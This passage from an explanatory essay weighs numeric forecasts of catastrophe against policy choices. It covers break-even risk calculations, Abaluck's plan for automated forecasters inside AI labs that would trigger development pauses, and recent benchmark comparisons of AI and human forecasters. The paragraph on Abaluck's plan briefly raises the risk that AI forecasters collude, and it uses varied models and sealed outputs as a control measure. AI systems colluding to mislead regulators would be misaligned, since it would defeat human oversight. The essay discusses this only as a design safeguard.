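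Giving forecasts as numbers also makes it easier to see disagreements that vague wording can hide. Williams and colleagues cite a survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%, and a study in which forecasts became less accurate after researchers rounded them into broad ranges. They acknowledge that a number can make a forecast seem more certain than the forecaster is.

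Narayanan and Kapoor argue that experts add no clarity by putting a number on a vague fear if officials then turn the number back into a vague feeling. Their example is the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. They consider that figure about a thousand times too high for the label.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose that governments adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably make extinction more likely. One reader objected that this claim needs evidence too. If the estimates are too uncertain to justify restrictions, they are also too uncertain to show that restrictions would backfire. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the burden of proof falls on people who want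 to limit others' freedom. That is a reasonable rule for laws, but it gives little guidance to a foundation deciding where to donate, or to a government considering a telephone line between leaders, which restricts nobody.

### Are relative risks any safer?

Narayanan and Kapoor criticize estimates of the probability of extinction, but comparing policies mostly requires estimating the proportion by which each policy would change that probability. Some of their objections are weaker against these relative estimates. If worried people inflate every probability by the same factor, the factor cancels when one forecast is divided by the other. There is also often some evidence about the mechanism through which a policy would work. Nobody has seen a nuclear war between great powers, but states have set up hotlines, used them and ignored them, and researchers can place test orders with companies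 that sell synthetic DNA to see whether their screening works.

Other objections apply more strongly to relative risks. A single forecast of extinction is hard to check, but nobody can ever check a relative risk for a one-time event. Evidence about a mechanism helps only partly. If failsafe reviews stop half of all mistaken launches, the effect on the total risk depends on what share of it comes from mistaken launches, and that share is as much a guess as the total. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that for AI, the baseline for a relative risk is also unclear. Climate scientists can describe a future without any effort to cut emissions, but AI companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful, so a forecaster has no clear picture of a world without mitigation.

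The nuclear specialists and superforecasters roughly agreed on the proportional cut in risk from all six policies, but the two camps in the project on AI risk disagreed widely about the effect of an international pause in AI development. Groups seem to agree more on relative risks when they have a similar understanding of how the danger works.

A decision-maker who trusts the relative risk more than the baseline can work backwards. At a limit of $100,000 per death, a $500 million grant has to avert 5,000 deaths, or 0.05 percentage points of risk. With the specialists' figures for the network (ten extra points of adoption and a 25% cut), the grant is worth making if the risk of catastrophe is at least

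0.05% / (0.10 × 0.25) = 2%

The superforecasters' figures give a break-even risk of about 4.2%, four times their own estimate of the risk. The official then has to judge only whether the risk is above or below that level, which is easier to defend in public than a precise figure. This approach is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose policies that suit a range of estimates.

### Forecasts as a trigger for regulation

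Abaluck's plan for regulating the most advanced AI would use the probabilities far more directly. Several automated forecasters would work in a secure environment inside each AI laboratory, built on different models so that they are less likely to collude. Only their forecasts and sealed explanations for the regulator could leave that environment. Each would forecast dangerous events over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the laboratory carried on as planned. A high forecast would trigger a pause in development and a human audit. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

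Each question would be as exact as a contract on a betting site. In Abaluck's example, the condition is that OpenAI releases a model named GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The outcome is a biological incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029, with access to the model as a substantial cause.

Giving the forecasters the laboratory's own code and notes should bring their conditional estimates much closer to causal ones, at least for the laboratory's decisions, an advantage that Abaluck doesn't mention. Hanson argues that the two kinds of estimate differ only when decision-makers know something the forecasters don't, and forecasters with this access would know most of what the laboratory knows.

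For the pause rule, Abaluck suggests combining several dangers into one headline figure by something like taking the highest forecast. But the highest of several noisy forecasts is biased upwards, as with policies. Suppose forecasters track six dangers, each with a true probability of 2%, and each forecast is equally likely to be one percentage point too high or too low, independently of the others. The headline figure would be 3% in 63 cases out of 64, so a 2.5% threshold would nearly always trigger a pause. The highest forecast can also understate the overall danger, since six independent dangers at 2% each give a chance of about 11% that at least one occurs.

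With this trigger, false alarms would also go undetected. If a high forecast stops a release, nobody learns what the release would have done, so only low forecasts get tested. To address this, Abaluck proposes checking the forecasters on questions that resolve often, such as the dates of model releases, the scores of unreleased models, minor security failures, and how much a new model can speed up the training of an older one. Those checks would show whether the forecasters are good at predicting AI progress, but in the XPT, skill at near-term questions had no detectable connection with views about catastrophe.

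Abaluck concedes that the most useful forecasts would compare the risk under different regulations, but he leaves them out because they would depend heavily on the details of each rule. His forecasts would show that some action is needed, but not which action. He also doesn't set a threshold for action, beyond saying that a chance of extinction above 10% within a year would call for immediate action.

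### How good are the automated forecasters?

In Abaluck's June 2026 analysis of ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the best models matched the median member of the public but trailed superforecasters. That gap has since nearly closed. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which more often call for judgment about one-off events.

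The institute had last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so it used statistical extrapolation to compare the 2026 systems with them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the comparison for relying on human forecasts from a single point in the past. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats and planned a new round with human forecasters for the fall.

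Metaculus has compared people and bots on the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's open summer contest in late August.

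So it is now reasonable to treat the best automated forecasters as roughly equal to skilled people on questions that resolve within months. This helps with catastrophes mainly because automated forecasters cost little to run and can answer far more questions than a human panel would. Researchers could ask them for the risk with and without each of a hundred policies, in every relevant state of the world. They would still have no track record on rare disasters or on the effects of policies, and a good forecaster can give a misleading answer to a badly framed question, as in the training pause example. Models trained on much the same text may also make more similar mistakes than people do.

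Some practitioners would object to an automatic trigger no matter how accurate it was. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, said at a conference in June 2026 that she wanted prediction to take her "up to the point of decision" and a responsible human to decide from there (Harvard Kennedy School, *How should policymakers use forecasting*, 2026). In Abaluck's plan, superforecasters would supplement the automated forecasts until the machines proved as good, but the human audit would come only after the pause.

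### Have decision-makers used the forecasts?

The strongest doubts are about demand for forecasts. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* argues that forecasting has received nearly $100 million from funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, and should have produced tangible gains by now. *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, by a former adviser at the UK Treasury, blames forecasters for paying too little attention to how governments make decisions.

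The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, giving a personal view, accepts part of this. He says that fitting conditional policy forecasts to decision-makers' needs is one of the field's big unsolved problems, but that decision-makers often find these forecasts the most helpful. He also says the institute's work has informed AI companies' safety policies and senior US national security officials, but that confidentiality prevents him from giving details. The clearest public example is a foundation's decision to fund better tests of AI ability, partly because XPT participants expected AI to master the existing tests within a few years. That decision drew on ordinary forecasts about AI progress, not on any estimate of a policy's effect.

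Karger is similarly cautious, and told Rodriguez that there is less evidence so far for the usefulness of subjective forecasts than for, say, weather forecasts. He thinks part of the problem is that officials can't easily defend a decision by citing a number from a group of strangers on the internet, and would rather rely on analysts who can explain the mechanisms. At the Harvard conference he urged researchers to begin with the questions that policymakers already have. Most of the studies of catastrophe began instead with researchers' own lists of policies. A foundation deciding whether to spend $500 million on a hotline would still need to ask what the hotline would cost to run, which governments would answer it, and how much the grant would change that.
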